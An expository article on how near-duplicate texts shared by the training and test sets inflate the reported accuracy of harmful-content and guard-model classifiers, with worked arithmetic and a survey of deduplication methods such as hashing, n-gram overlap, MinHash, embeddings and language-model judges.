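# Near-duplicates shared by training and test data, and the measured accuracy of harmful-content classifiers

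## How near-duplicates reach both the training and the test data

A harmful-content classifier is a model that labels a text as harmful or harmless. Older classifiers detect hate speech, harassment and profanity in social-media posts. Newer ones, which developers call guard models, screen the prompts people send to an AI system or the outputs it returns. A large part of this screening is misuse detection, which means finding requests or outputs that would help someone do harm with the system.

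Developers usually report how well a classifier performs on a held-out test set, meaning labelled examples that they kept out of training. Readers use the result to predict how the classifier will handle new requests. That prediction can be too optimistic if the training data contains near-duplicates of test examples, a problem called near-duplicate leakage. Two practical questions are how much the leakage inflates the score and what developers should check before they publish one.

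### From labelled texts to a score

A guard model normally runs separately from the assistant it protects. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a typical arrangement, with one check on the user's request before the assistant generates anything and another on the reply before it is delivered. The surrounding application decides what happens after an unsafe verdict. For incoming prompts, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) lists blocking, routing, logging, escalation and additional review as options.

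To train a classifier, developers gather texts, label each one, and adjust the model's parameters so that its output matches the labels as often as possible. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model that the Qwen team trained on over 1.19 million examples. People labelled some of them, and several language models labelled others by vote. The trained model scores each new text, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. HiveTraceGuard-Pro answers with whichever word scores higher, "safe" or "unsafe", which amounts to a threshold of 0.5.

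A model could get every training example right by storing it. Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, compare this extreme case to a lookup table and contrast it with generalisation, the ability to handle texts that differ from the stored ones. Both can produce high accuracy on the training data, but a held-out test set can distinguish them, provided its examples really are new.

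Most published scores come from a table of counts like this one, for an invented test set of 1,000 texts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless | 80 | 720 | 800 |

Recall is the share of harmful examples that the classifier flags, here 160/200 = 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of harmless examples that it flags, 80/800 = 0.10. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are harmful, 160/240 = 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73. Seven of the nineteen benchmark groups that Oblakov and colleagues used contain only attacks, so they can be used to measure recall but not how often the classifier flags harmless text.

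All of these figures are for a single threshold. A lower threshold would flag more texts, both harmful and harmless, so recall and the false positive rate would tend to rise together. AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, does not depend on the threshold. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) defines it as the probability that a random harmful example gets a higher score than a random harmless one, with 0.5 as chance. Calculating AUC normally requires the underlying scores, but the counts would be enough if the classifier in the table gave only two scores, one for "flag" and one for "pass". The harmful text would then score higher than the harmless one in 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of pairs and tie with it in 26%. Counting each tie as half, the AUC would be 0.85.

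### What counts as a copy

The question "How do I remove red wine from a white carpet?" and the same question in capital letters are exact duplicates once a checker standardises the case. A near-duplicate is a text whose similarity to another passes a stated threshold under a stated measure. Replacing "carpet" with "rug" produces a version that shares nine of the eleven distinct words across the two texts. Their Jaccard similarity (shared elements divided by all distinct elements) is therefore 0.82, which passes a threshold of 0.8. A semantic duplicate has the same meaning in different words. "What gets a merlot stain out of a pale rug?" shares only the word "a" with the original, so a check that compares words would miss it. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) treats exact duplicates, partial matches and paraphrases as contamination that can inflate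 a benchmark result.

Similar wording does not guarantee similar meaning. "How do I remove red wine from a white carpet?" and "How do I remove white wine from a red carpet?" contain the same ten words but are different questions. Guard-model developers deliberately write such pairs. The Qwen team matched a request for instructions to make a bomb with one for instructions to make a cake, so that its model would not treat the verb "make" as a sign of danger. A test example may therefore have a near-duplicate in the training data with the opposite label, and a classifier that merely repeated that label would misclassify the test example.

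Whether copies end up in both the training and the test data depends on how developers divide the data. In a random split, they assign each example to one side at random. Elangovan and colleagues call this common practice and warn that it can put similar examples on both sides. A group split keeps all versions of a source text together. *Not Safe for All* (2026), on filters for image generators, keeps each base prompt on the same side as its five paraphrases in different dialects. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) keeps together families of test questions that share a "semantic core". Mishra and colleagues define groups more broadly, keeping a rewrite and its original together with any near-duplicates and any minimally different pair with opposite labels. A leave-one-dataset-out test goes further, with developers training on all datasets but one and testing on the one left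 out. Copies can still end up on both sides if the datasets derive from a common source.

*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), a study of time-series benchmarks, points out that the task determines whether a group split is valid. A system that has to re-identify known individuals needs those individuals in both the training and the test data, whereas a system that has to recognise a class in new individuals must be tested on individuals it was not trained on. Similarly, in misuse detection, an operator who wants to stop a known attack from circulating again has good reason to test on copies of it, but it is a mistake to read the resulting score as evidence about new requests.

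### Routes across the split

Reposting is the oldest way that near-duplicates get into both the training and the test data. Mu, Jin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication* that social-media data holds so many copies because users post repeatedly about the same event, automated accounts multiply the same message, and researchers who collect posts by keyword gather the copies together. Some copies show up only during preprocessing. For example, two posts that differ only in the user they address become identical once a researcher replaces user names with a placeholder.

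Developers of guard models create many of the near-duplicates in their data themselves, by rewording requests to test whether a classifier still recognises them. The rewordings that Mishra and colleagues draw on include slang, dialect, technical vocabulary and misspellings, and some add an argument that the request is legitimate. Each keeps the original's label. A random split of such a collection would put versions of the same request in both the training and test sets, so the test would measure tolerance to rewording more than the ability to recognise an unfamiliar harm.

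Templates are another source of near-duplicates. A jailbreak template is reusable text meant to make a model comply, with a slot for the actual request. Oblakov and colleagues made 19,398 training examples by placing harmful requests inside templates from several attack toolkits. When one long template surrounds many short requests, any two examples share most of their words even if the requests are unrelated. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) describes the same pattern in web text, where pages are often identical apart from the names of places, products and dates, and exact matching fails to pair them. Templates can also produce many examples. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), a review of 144 open safety datasets, cites a bias test that combines 26 sentence templates with around 600 descriptive terms to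 make some 460,000 test cases.

Training and test data for classifiers of outputs can also share near-duplicates because one prompt can have many answers. In *PKU-SAFERLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) provide 265,000 labelled question-answer pairs from 44,600 prompts, or about six pairs per prompt. They generated many answers to each prompt and kept those that differed most from one another. But all pairs from the same prompt contain an identical question, so if a classifier takes the question and answer together as input, a random split will put the same question in both its training and its test data.

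Translation and altered spelling preserve a text's content while changing most of its characters. The Qwen team translated its data into 15 additional languages. About a tenth of the training data for HiveTraceGuard-Pro consists of existing examples altered with random capitals, letters typed on the wrong keyboard layout, numerals in place of letters, or invisible characters between letters. Oblakov and colleagues acknowledge that their search for leakage, which compares words within one language, cannot detect translated copies or copies with altered spelling.

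Near-duplicates can also pass from one dataset to another. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 safety datasets published in 2024 drew wholly or partly on earlier datasets, up from 10 of 43 in 2023. A developer who trains on one dataset and tests on another derived from it may believe that the two are independent. The Qwen team, for instance, built a new test of model reasoning by running prompts from the test set of BeaverTails, an older collection of labelled question-answer pairs, through newer models, so only the answers and labels are new. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that filtered subsets of BeaverTails used by researchers overlap between training and evaluation, and replaces them with three separate sets. Pooling several datasets carries the same risk, so *Chain of Risk* (2026) removes near-duplicates from a pool of seven before splitting it.

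Public test sets also end up in later training data, sometimes through no fault of their developers. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) observes that the boundary between datasets for evaluating safety and datasets for fine-tuning is unclear, and that researchers adapt some evaluation datasets for fine-tuning. Oblakov and colleagues took training examples from the same repository they used for their Russian test of prompt injection (text that tries to override a system's instructions), and created variants of some of its contents with altered spellings. Researchers can also discard a dataset's original split into training and test parts. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) merges the two released parts of a public prompt-injection dataset and drops duplicate strings before making its own split. This is harmless for a classifier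 trained from scratch on the new split, but the new test part would contain familiar texts for a guard model already trained on the released training part.

### Why harmful requests repeat

This kind of repetition could occur in any text collection, but collections of harmful requests are especially prone to it because researchers have few original requests to work with. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 144 datasets and found very few made up of natural conversations between people and language models. About half of the 144 were handwritten, mostly by the researchers who published them, and many others were expanded from a small set of examples with the help of a language model.

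AdvBench, one of the most widely used sources of harmful requests, grew from a small set of instructions. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) reports that AdvBench's makers wrote 50 instructions by hand and generated ten new ones from each, and that the finished set holds 521. If a developer splits a set like this at random, with 80% for training, the chance that all ten variants of one instruction land on the same side is about 11%. Any variant in the test set will almost certainly have another variant of the same instruction in the training data. How many of these variants count as near-duplicates depends on the measure and the threshold.

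Researchers repeatedly use the same few collections. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey, notes that papers on deliberate attacks increasingly use AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. Even collections written separately cover similar topics. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) compares 250 training requests from AdvBench with HarmBench and reports no duplicated prompts but related intentions, so it does not claim that the two sets are semantically independent.

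Of the datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, 112 are for evaluation only, so a developer who needs labelled harmful requests has a strong incentive to train on someone else's test set. Mishra and colleagues do this openly. Their training data includes examples from AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, among others, and they rely on their group split to keep related examples out of the test data.

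### Labelled training data and pretraining data

Developers commonly build a guard model by taking a general-purpose language model and training it further on labelled examples. HiveTraceGuard-Pro and Qwen3Guard both build on Qwen3 models. The base model was already pretrained on a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, and that text may include a public test set. Lee and colleagues treat this kind of overlap as a separate problem from duplication between a model's own training and validation data, and the distinction also matters for classifiers.

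With near-duplicate leakage, the labelled training data contains a test text, or something close to it, with the label the classifier must learn to give. The same text may also appear in the base model's pretraining data, unlabelled and among billions of other passages. This probably affects the classifier's score less, and it is harder to trace. Developers can search their own labelled examples, but they often have no access to the pretraining corpus of someone else's base model, and a group split of the labelled data does not remove test texts from that corpus.

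Fixing this is therefore mostly up to whoever trains the base model. The developers of the open language model *Olmo 3* (2025) searched the data for a late stage of its training and removed passages that matched any part of their evaluation benchmarks. They focused on that stage because earlier research suggests that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. A guard model is trained on its labelled examples even later.

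## How a shared near-duplicate raises the score: the arithmetic

A near-duplicate in the labelled training data affects the score only if it changes the classifier's verdict on a test example. Four quantities determine the size of the effect. Let d be the share of test examples that are "copied", meaning that they have a near-duplicate in the training data. Let a_d be the classifier's accuracy on the copied examples, a_u its accuracy on the rest, and a_d′ the accuracy it would have on the copied examples if it were retrained without any of their near-duplicates.

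### The formula and its limit

The measured accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy on the two groups:

measured accuracy = d·a_d + (1 − d)·a_u

Without the near-duplicates it would be d·a_d′ + (1 − d)·a_u. Subtracting one from the other leaves the part of the score that comes from leakage:

inflation = d·(a_d − a_d′)

Since a_d is at most 1, inflation is at most d·(1 − a_d′). If 10% of the test examples are copied and the classifier would get 95% of those right without leakage, leakage can add at most half a percentage point.

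Suppose a quarter of the examples in a test set have near-duplicates in the training data. If a classifier gets 98% of those examples right and 84% of the rest, its measured accuracy is 0.25 × 0.98 + 0.75 × 0.84 = 87.5%. Suppose that retraining it without the near-duplicates would lower the 98% to 92% and leave the 84% unchanged. Its score would then be 86.0%, so the near-duplicates inflate the score by 1.5 points. The inflation could not exceed 0.25 × 0.08 = 2.0 points, even if the classifier had memorized every near-duplicate, because it would get only 8% of the copied examples wrong without them.

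The formula simplifies by holding a_u fixed. Removing near-duplicates makes the training set smaller and changes its mix, and either could alter the accuracy on uncopied examples. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) compares models trained with and without duplicates, both tested on duplicate-free code. A model that names functions did slightly better when trained without duplicates (an F1 of 46.0% against 44.7%), while the accuracy of one that names variables fell from 34.4% to 29.4%.

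Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, ran a more direct check on classifiers that identify malware from pictures of its bytes. They kept every copy of a test image out of training, then compared training sets of distinct images with larger sets that also contained copies of those images. The larger sets held 1.2 to 2.3 times as many images, but accuracy changed by no more than 1.3 points on any of the five benchmarks. They concluded that the higher scores under a random split came from test images with a copy in training, not from the size of the training set.

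Measuring a_d′ requires training the classifier again. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) estimated a similar quantity for individual documents. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 language models, each on a random quarter of the documents. For each document, they compared the accuracy of models that had trained on it with that of models that had not. The difference was usually small for documents with many near-duplicates, since a model that had missed one copy had probably trained on another. This could also mislead a developer auditing a classifier. If a test request has five near-duplicates in the training data and the developer removes only one, accuracy on that request will barely change, however much the five together contribute to it.

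### Why the uncopied examples are a poor yardstick

An easier method is to subtract the score on the uncopied examples from the score on the full test set. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, call this difference the estimated performance gain and use it to compare ways of detecting benchmark text in pretraining data. They acknowledge that comparing the two scores shows only a correlation.

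In the worked example, the difference is 87.5 − 84.0 = 3.5 points, more than twice the true inflation. The extra 2.0 points come from the copied examples being easier, not from leakage. Without any copies in training, the classifier would have got 92% of them right, against 84% of the others. This is plausible for real data, because a request that people repost and reword many times is probably of a common type, and the training data will contain many other requests of that type.

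Copied examples can also be harder than average, and then the cheap method understates the inflation. Each row below is consistent with the same observed results (98% on the copied quarter, 84% on the rest, 87.5% overall):

| Accuracy on copied examples without their copies | Overall score without the copies | True inflation | Estimate from uncopied examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 87.5% | 0 points | 3.5 points |
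| 92% | 86.0% | 1.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 84% | 84.0% | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 70% | 80.5% | 7.0 points | 3.5 points |

The estimate is correct only in the third row, where the copied examples are exactly as hard as the others.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, demonstrated the problem with pairs of language models. One model in each pair had trained on certain test questions and the other had not, so the second model's score was the clean score. Dropping the contaminated questions from the test recovered the clean score when those questions were a random selection, but left a test that was too easy when they were the hard ones. In that case, a correction also needed an estimate of how the model would have done on the dropped questions without training on them. Wei and colleagues propose that developers insert some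 test examples into the training data at known rates and use them to calibrate the correction.

The two estimates differ widely in a study of purchase records. Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, trained classifiers to assign commodity codes to short descriptions of purchases by California state agencies. After a random split, DistilBERT, a small language model, scored 43.8% overall, with 54.0% on descriptions that had appeared in training and 29.6% on new ones. Subtracting the score on new descriptions from the overall score gives an estimated inflation of 14.2 points. With a group split by description, the model scored 40.4%, only 3.4 points below its overall score on the random split. The 3.4-point estimate may be somewhat low, because the group split left near-duplicates in place and gave the model more varied training data. Even so, most of the 14.2-point gap probably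 reflects differences between the descriptions that tend to repeat and those that don't.

Gupta also found that the loss depended on the classifier. A method that copies the code of the most similar training description lost 8.6 points on the California data, while one that compares each description with the average for each code lost 1.3, so no standard correction would fit both. On a second dataset, from Washington State, leakage hid which of two classifiers was better. The nearest-match method scored 87.5% and DistilBERT 87.1% under the random split, but DistilBERT led by 83.0% to 79.5% under the group split.

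Developers who cannot afford to retrain a classifier can still compare its scores on copied and uncopied test items that are otherwise similar. Larson and Leach reweighted the uncopied images so that each malware family had the same share as among the copied ones. The copied images still scored higher, by 4.8 points on one benchmark and 32.9 on another. For misuse data, a developer might match on the type of harm, the source dataset and the length of the request. Any differences the developer doesn't match on would remain.

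Comparisons between models can mislead in similar ways. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares models that could have trained on a benchmark with models too old to have done so. The older models were also much weaker, and on one mathematics test the estimated effect of contamination changed sign depending on how the analysts weighted the questions.

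### When a copy changes nothing or lowers the score

Inflation is close to zero when the classifier would get the copied examples right without help. A prompt that asks outright for bomb-making instructions is a likely example. A large d is therefore weak evidence of a large effect. Singh and colleagues flagged up to about 50% of the questions in COPA and SIQA, two tests of everyday reasoning, and found no meaningful effect on any model's score. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a technical report on Meta's language models, estimates the share at 52% for Natural Questions, a question-answering test, and also reports virtually no effect. Both results concern pretraining data, and both rely on comparing copied examples with uncopied ones. That comparison would also show little effect if the copies had helped but the copied questions were harder than average.

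Inflation turns negative when near-duplicates have conflicting labels. Suppose the classifier in the worked example would get 92% of the copied examples right if it trained without their copies, but gets only 80% right when it trains with them because many of the copies carry the opposite label. The inflation is then 0.25 × (0.80 − 0.92) = −3.0 points, and removing the copies from the training data would raise the score.

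Such conflicts are common in at least one widely used dataset. *On Analyzing Annotation Consistency in Online Abusive Behavior Datasets* (Awal, Cao and colleagues, 2020) examines about 100,000 tweets labelled as normal, spam, abusive or hateful. More than 10% were retweets, and most of those had inconsistent labels. Annotators marked one retweet as hateful in one place and normal in another. Awal and colleagues suspect that different people labelled the identical texts.

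Conflicting labels also limit the accuracy any classifier can reach. A classifier that sees only the text must give identical texts the same answer, so it does best by choosing the most frequent label for each. In Gupta's California data, 9.8% of distinct descriptions had more than one code, but they accounted for 47.6% of all rows, and the highest possible accuracy was 79.4%. Copies that raise the score and copies that lower it can offset each other in an average, so a developer who finds little inflation overall should still count the copied pairs whose labels disagree.

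### Recall, false positives and AUC

The formula also works for recall, with d as the share of harmful test examples that are copied, and for the false positive rate, with d as the share of harmless ones. The two shares can be very different. In a test set of 200 harmful and 800 harmless texts, for example, half of the harmful texts might be copied and none of the harmless ones, so that only 10% of all examples are copied. If the copies raise recall on the affected texts from 70% to 90%, accuracy goes up by 2 points but overall recall goes up by 10.

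Leakage makes the measured false positive rate too low. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1.0% of new harmless texts but only 0.1% of harmless texts that have a near-duplicate in the training data. If 30% of the harmless test examples have such a near-duplicate, the measured rate is 0.3 × 0.1% + 0.7 × 1.0% = 0.73%. An operator who relied on this figure would expect 7,300 false alarms from a million new harmless requests but get 10,000. A developer who used the same test set to choose a threshold for a target false positive rate would set the threshold too low.

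AUC is more exposed to leakage because it compares pairs of texts, one harmful and one harmless. With 25% of the harmful and 30% of the harmless examples copied, 1 − 0.75 × 0.70 = 47.5% of the pairs include at least one copied text. Leakage could affect any of these pairs, but it changes the AUC only if it changes which text in a pair scores higher.

### Copies within the test set

Near-duplicates can also occur within the test set, whether or not the training data contains them too, and they give some requests more weight than others. If 50 of 1,000 test examples are versions of the same jailbreak, up to five percentage points of the score depend on nearly a single decision by the classifier. Allamanis suggests weighting each example by 1/c, where c is the number of copies in its group, so that every group counts once.

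Repeated examples also make the score less precise than the size of the test set implies. Researchers who study people in groups, such as pupils in classes, correct for this with a standard adjustment called the design effect. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives it as 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of members per group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Dividing the number of examples by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would carry the same information.

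If a test set of 1,000 examples consists of 200 requests in five versions each, with a within-group correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2, and the effective sample size is 1,000/4.2, or about 238. At 90% accuracy, the 95% margin of error for 1,000 independent examples is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or about 1.9 points. For 238 examples, it is about 3.8 points. A two-point lead over another classifier might look meaningful with the first margin, but it is well within the second.

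*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a version of this calculation that uses the score on each question and allows groups of different sizes. One of the tests it examines, MGSM, has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 mathematics problems translated into several languages. Treating the translations of each problem as a group raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the 2,500 questions measure accuracy about as precisely as 700 independent ones would. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled. Guard-model test sets that contain translations or rewordings of the same prompts need the same adjustment, even after a group split, because the split can put all five versions of a request into the test set together.

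### New requests or expected traffic

Real traffic contains repeats too, so a copied test example is a flaw only if the developer wants to predict performance on new requests. The calculations so far assume that goal.

*Data duplication* (Kołcz, Chowdhury and Alspector, 2003) considered this problem for spam filters at the internet company AOL. Duplicates occur naturally in email because spammers send the same message in bulk. Duplicates in a training sample are useful information about what the filter will face if the sample fairly reflects later traffic. Kołcz and colleagues expected the frequencies of duplicates in the two to differ in most cases, because developers collect the sample over a long period, often under different conditions, and the messages people send in bulk change. They therefore scored filters on unique messages, reasoning that any kind of message might be the next to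 arrive in volume.

To measure the harm from such a mismatch, they removed likely duplicates from a collection of about 58,000 emails and kept a third of the remainder for testing. They then copied a random tenth of the training spam until that portion was up to 100 times its original size. At the highest level, AUC on the duplicate-free test set fell from 0.917 to 0.907 for a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as separate evidence, and from 0.946 to 0.931 for a perceptron, a simple linear classifier. These losses are modest for such a lopsided training set. Because the copies were only in the training data, the experiment shows how repetition can distort what a classifier learns, but not how much leakage inflates a test score.

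The error in the published score depends on how often future traffic repeats the training data. Let q be the share of future traffic that does, and keep the accuracies from the worked example, 98% on repeats and 84% on everything else. If q is 0.25, as in the test set, the classifier will get 87.5% of the traffic right, which matches the published score. If q is 0.05, it will get 84.7% right, so the published score is 2.8 points too high. If q is 0.60, it will get 92.4% right, so the published score is too low.

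This share depends on how the data is split. In Gupta's data on Washington purchases, 61.2% of test descriptions had already appeared in the training data under a random split, compared with 27.2% when Gupta trained on earlier periods and tested on later ones.

The appropriate target depends on the use. Allamanis contrasts two tools for programmers. One suggests the next piece of code as someone types, and should be tested without duplicates because people paste repeated code instead of typing it. The other restores readable names to scrambled code, which often includes copies of well-known libraries, so its test data should include duplicates.

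Gupta's company sells a product that first looks up exact matches in a customer's past records, then sends only the remaining descriptions to a model. Human reviewers accepted 32.4% of the model's suggestions, close to the 31.9% and 34.8% that two classifiers had scored on new descriptions in the California data. The comparison is loose because the 32.4% figure combines 1,084 suggestions from three organisations with different categories, but a score that included repeats would have been a poor guide to the model's performance on the descriptions it handles.

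An operator who already blocks known attacks by matching their text also needs to know how the guard model performs on new requests. In the worked example, the best estimate for new requests is 86.0% if they resemble the whole test set, and 84.0% if they resemble only its uncopied part. An operator whose guard model has to catch the known attacks as well needs an estimate for expected traffic that states the share of repeats it assumes. A figure for "inflation" is meaningful only once the developer says which of these accuracies the score is supposed to predict.

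## How near-duplicates are found, and how the threshold changes the count

How much near-duplicates inflate measured accuracy depends on d, the share of test examples with a near-duplicate in the training data. To calculate d, a developer must first choose a similarity measure, a threshold and a search method, and a different choice can make d several times larger or smaller.

Most people would read "How do I reset the office door alarm?" and "How can I reset the office door alarm?" as the same question. The table compares the two under several common measures, ignoring capitals and punctuation, with a cut-off of 0.7 for each measure.

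| Measure | Similarity | Near-duplicates at 0.7? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | none | no |
| Edit similarity, characters | 0.92 | yes |
| Edit similarity, words | 0.88 | yes |
| Jaccard, single words | 0.78 | yes |
| Jaccard, four-character sequences | 0.72 | yes |
| Jaccard, two-word sequences | 0.56 | no |
| Jaccard, three-word sequences | 0.50 | no |
| Jaccard, five-word sequences | 0.33 | no |

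### Hashing and edit distance

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code that is always the same for identical texts and almost always different for different ones. To find exact duplicates, a developer hashes every training text, stores the codes, and looks up the code of each test text. This is fast even for very large collections, but changing a single character in a text produces an unrelated code, so the alarm questions do not match.

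Developers therefore standardise texts before hashing them. The procedure for *MixtureVitae* (2025), an open collection of pretraining data, converts variant Unicode characters to a standard form, changes all letters to lower case, splits the text into words and drops common English words. If the list of dropped words included "how", "do", "can", "I" and "the", both alarm questions would be reduced to "reset office door alarm" and become exact duplicates. Dropping words can also make texts with opposite meanings identical, as would happen to "Which mushrooms are safe to eat?" and "Which mushrooms are not safe to eat?" if the list included "not".

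Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Lee and colleagues convert it into a similarity:

edit similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

The alarm questions differ by one word in eight, so their similarity is 1 − 1/8 = 0.88. Counted in characters, they differ by three edits in 37, which gives 0.92. Edit distance works well for misspellings and small wording changes, but badly when someone reorders a text or surrounds it with other material. Placing an eight-word request inside a 200-word jailbreak template takes 200 insertions, so the similarity between the request and the result is only 1 − 200/208 = 0.04. The calculation is also slow, and Lee and colleagues used it only to check candidate pairs from a faster method.

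### Overlap of words and characters

Most searches for near-duplicates compare n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or characters. Jaccard similarity works with n-grams of any length. The alarm questions share seven of nine distinct words, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.78. They share four of eight distinct three-word sequences, which gives 0.50. A developer using a cut-off of 0.7 would therefore count the pair as near-duplicates when comparing single words but not when comparing three-word sequences.

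Longer sequences make accidental matches rarer, but changing one word can break up to n matching sequences, where n is the sequence length in words. This matters most for short texts. Each alarm question contains only one eight-word sequence, and the two sequences differ. Neither question is long enough to contain a thirteen-word sequence, so a search for those would miss even an exact copy. Yet developers of large language models commonly search for sequences of this length. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the published methods for nine model releases and found n-gram sizes from 10 to 20. Those sizes may suit web pages and long exam questions, but many harmful requests are a single short sentence.

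Lee and colleagues searched LM1B, a collection of sentences from news commentary, for shared passages of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). The search matched only 0.02% of the tokens in the validation data, because 90% of the texts were shorter than 50 tokens. Their n-gram method found a near-duplicate in the training data for 4.9% of the validation examples.

Matching on character n-grams handles misspellings better than matching on word n-grams, because a typing error changes only a few character n-grams. But most texts in a language share very short character n-grams, which may be why Oblakov and colleagues replaced a four-character rule that had removed 92–96% of candidate training rows.

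Containment divides by the n-grams of one text only, usually the test example:

containment = n-grams shared by both texts / n-grams in the test example

Containment, the share of one text's word sequences that also appear in another, is useful when one text sits inside the other. An eight-word request has six three-word sequences. Inside a 200-word template, those make up six of about 206, so the Jaccard similarity is 0.03, but the containment is 1. Templates also make unrelated requests look like near-duplicates. If two unrelated eight-word requests each come after the same 200-word template, the combined texts have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.93. A developer who knows the template can remove it before comparing the requests.

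Model developers use several variants of these rules. *Olmo 3* describes sampling n-grams from each training document at regular intervals and, after a match, counting how many neighbouring n-grams also matched. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes a search for eight-token sequences that found 197,149 matches, about 172,000 of which scored 0.95 or higher. The search could only find copies that preserved eight tokens in a row, so these scores don't show that most copies in the data were nearly exact. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that the search would miss paraphrased and translated test items.

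Before searching for overlap, the *MixtureVitae* procedure drops every thirteen-word sequence in a test set that also occurs in the same benchmark's training part. A developer who used the procedure to check a guard model trained on that part would discard some of the overlap they were looking for.

### MinHash and the chance of finding a pair

With 500,000 training texts and 2,000 test texts, there are a billion pairs to compare. MinHash reduces the work by replacing each text's set of n-grams with a short signature.

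The developer applies a hash function to every n-gram in a text and keeps the smallest value, then repeats this with, for example, 100 different hash functions. For a random hash function, every n-gram that occurs in either of two texts is equally likely to have the smallest value. The two texts get the same minimum if that n-gram occurs in both, which happens with probability s, their Jaccard similarity. The share of the 100 hash functions that give both texts the same minimum is therefore an estimate of s.

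Comparing all the signatures would still take a billion steps, so developers add a technique called locality-sensitive hashing. They cut each signature into b bands of r values and compare two texts only if at least one whole band matches. All r values in a band match with probability s^r. No band matches with probability (1 − s^r)^b, so the chance that the search proposes the pair is

1 − (1 − s^r)^b

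With 20 bands of five values, the search has an above 99.9% chance of finding a pair with a similarity of 0.8, a 47% chance at 0.5 and a 5% chance at 0.3. It would almost certainly find the alarm questions if the developer compared single words, but with three-word sequences it would be slightly more likely to miss them than to find them.

The search proposes fewer pairs when each band has more values, and more pairs when there are more bands. Lee and colleagues compared five-word sequences using 450 bands of 20 values (their paper swaps the meanings of b and r). Under the formula, this setting finds 99.5% of pairs at a similarity of 0.8, 30% at 0.7 and fewer than 0.1% at 0.5. MinHash only approximates Jaccard similarity, which is low for a paraphrase that shares few words with the original. No choice of bands will reliably find such a paraphrase without also proposing huge numbers of unrelated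 pairs.

### Embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors a and b:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two text embeddings is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It can match a question about merlot on a pale rug with one about red wine on a white carpet, even though they share almost no words.

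Texts on the same topic also get similar vectors, even when they ask different things. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* compares four methods on the same data. Between GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and one of the training sets, exact matching flagged nothing, eight-word overlap flagged 0.08% and embedding similarity flagged 90.6%. When a language model assessed the matches, the figure fell to 0.8%.

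The same cosine threshold also means different things for different embedding models. *Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026), an audit of training data for solving physics problems, used two embedding models to compare 14,294 training records with 500 olympiad problems. At a threshold of 0.85, one model flagged 763 records and the other flagged 514, all of which were among the 763. At 0.95, the counts were 520 and 506. The two models gave similar results for close copies but not for looser matches, which exact matching cannot settle.

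### A language model as judge

Because embeddings find many candidates but can't reliably separate duplicates from texts on the same topic, some researchers use a language model to check each candidate pair. Yang's audit first flags pairs whose five-word sequences have a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.4, then adds pairs whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. Finally, it uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to classify each candidate as a close duplicate or only on the same topic. Yang compared 42,000 records from SciInstruct, a public set of science problems, with six physics tests. The five-word comparison flagged no pairs. The embedding comparison flagged 4,846, of which the model classified 134 as close duplicates.

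The judge also makes errors, which matter more when real duplicates are rare. Suppose 5,000 candidate pairs include 100 duplicates. A judge that wrongly accepts 5% of the others adds 245 false duplicates, more than twice the number of real ones. Spiesberger and colleagues checked their judge against 190 pairs they had labelled themselves. It accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs they considered different, but missed 30.4% of the competitive-programming pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem. They had a stronger model re-examine the accepted pairs to reduce false positives. Yang relied on spot checks and left validation against human labels for later.

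A judge also needs a definition of a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues counted a training problem as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it was enough to solve the test problem. This definition is much broader than rewordings of the same problem. The developer of a harmful-content classifier would have to decide, for example, whether two requests for the same kind of fraud against different victims count as duplicates.

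### What standard filters miss

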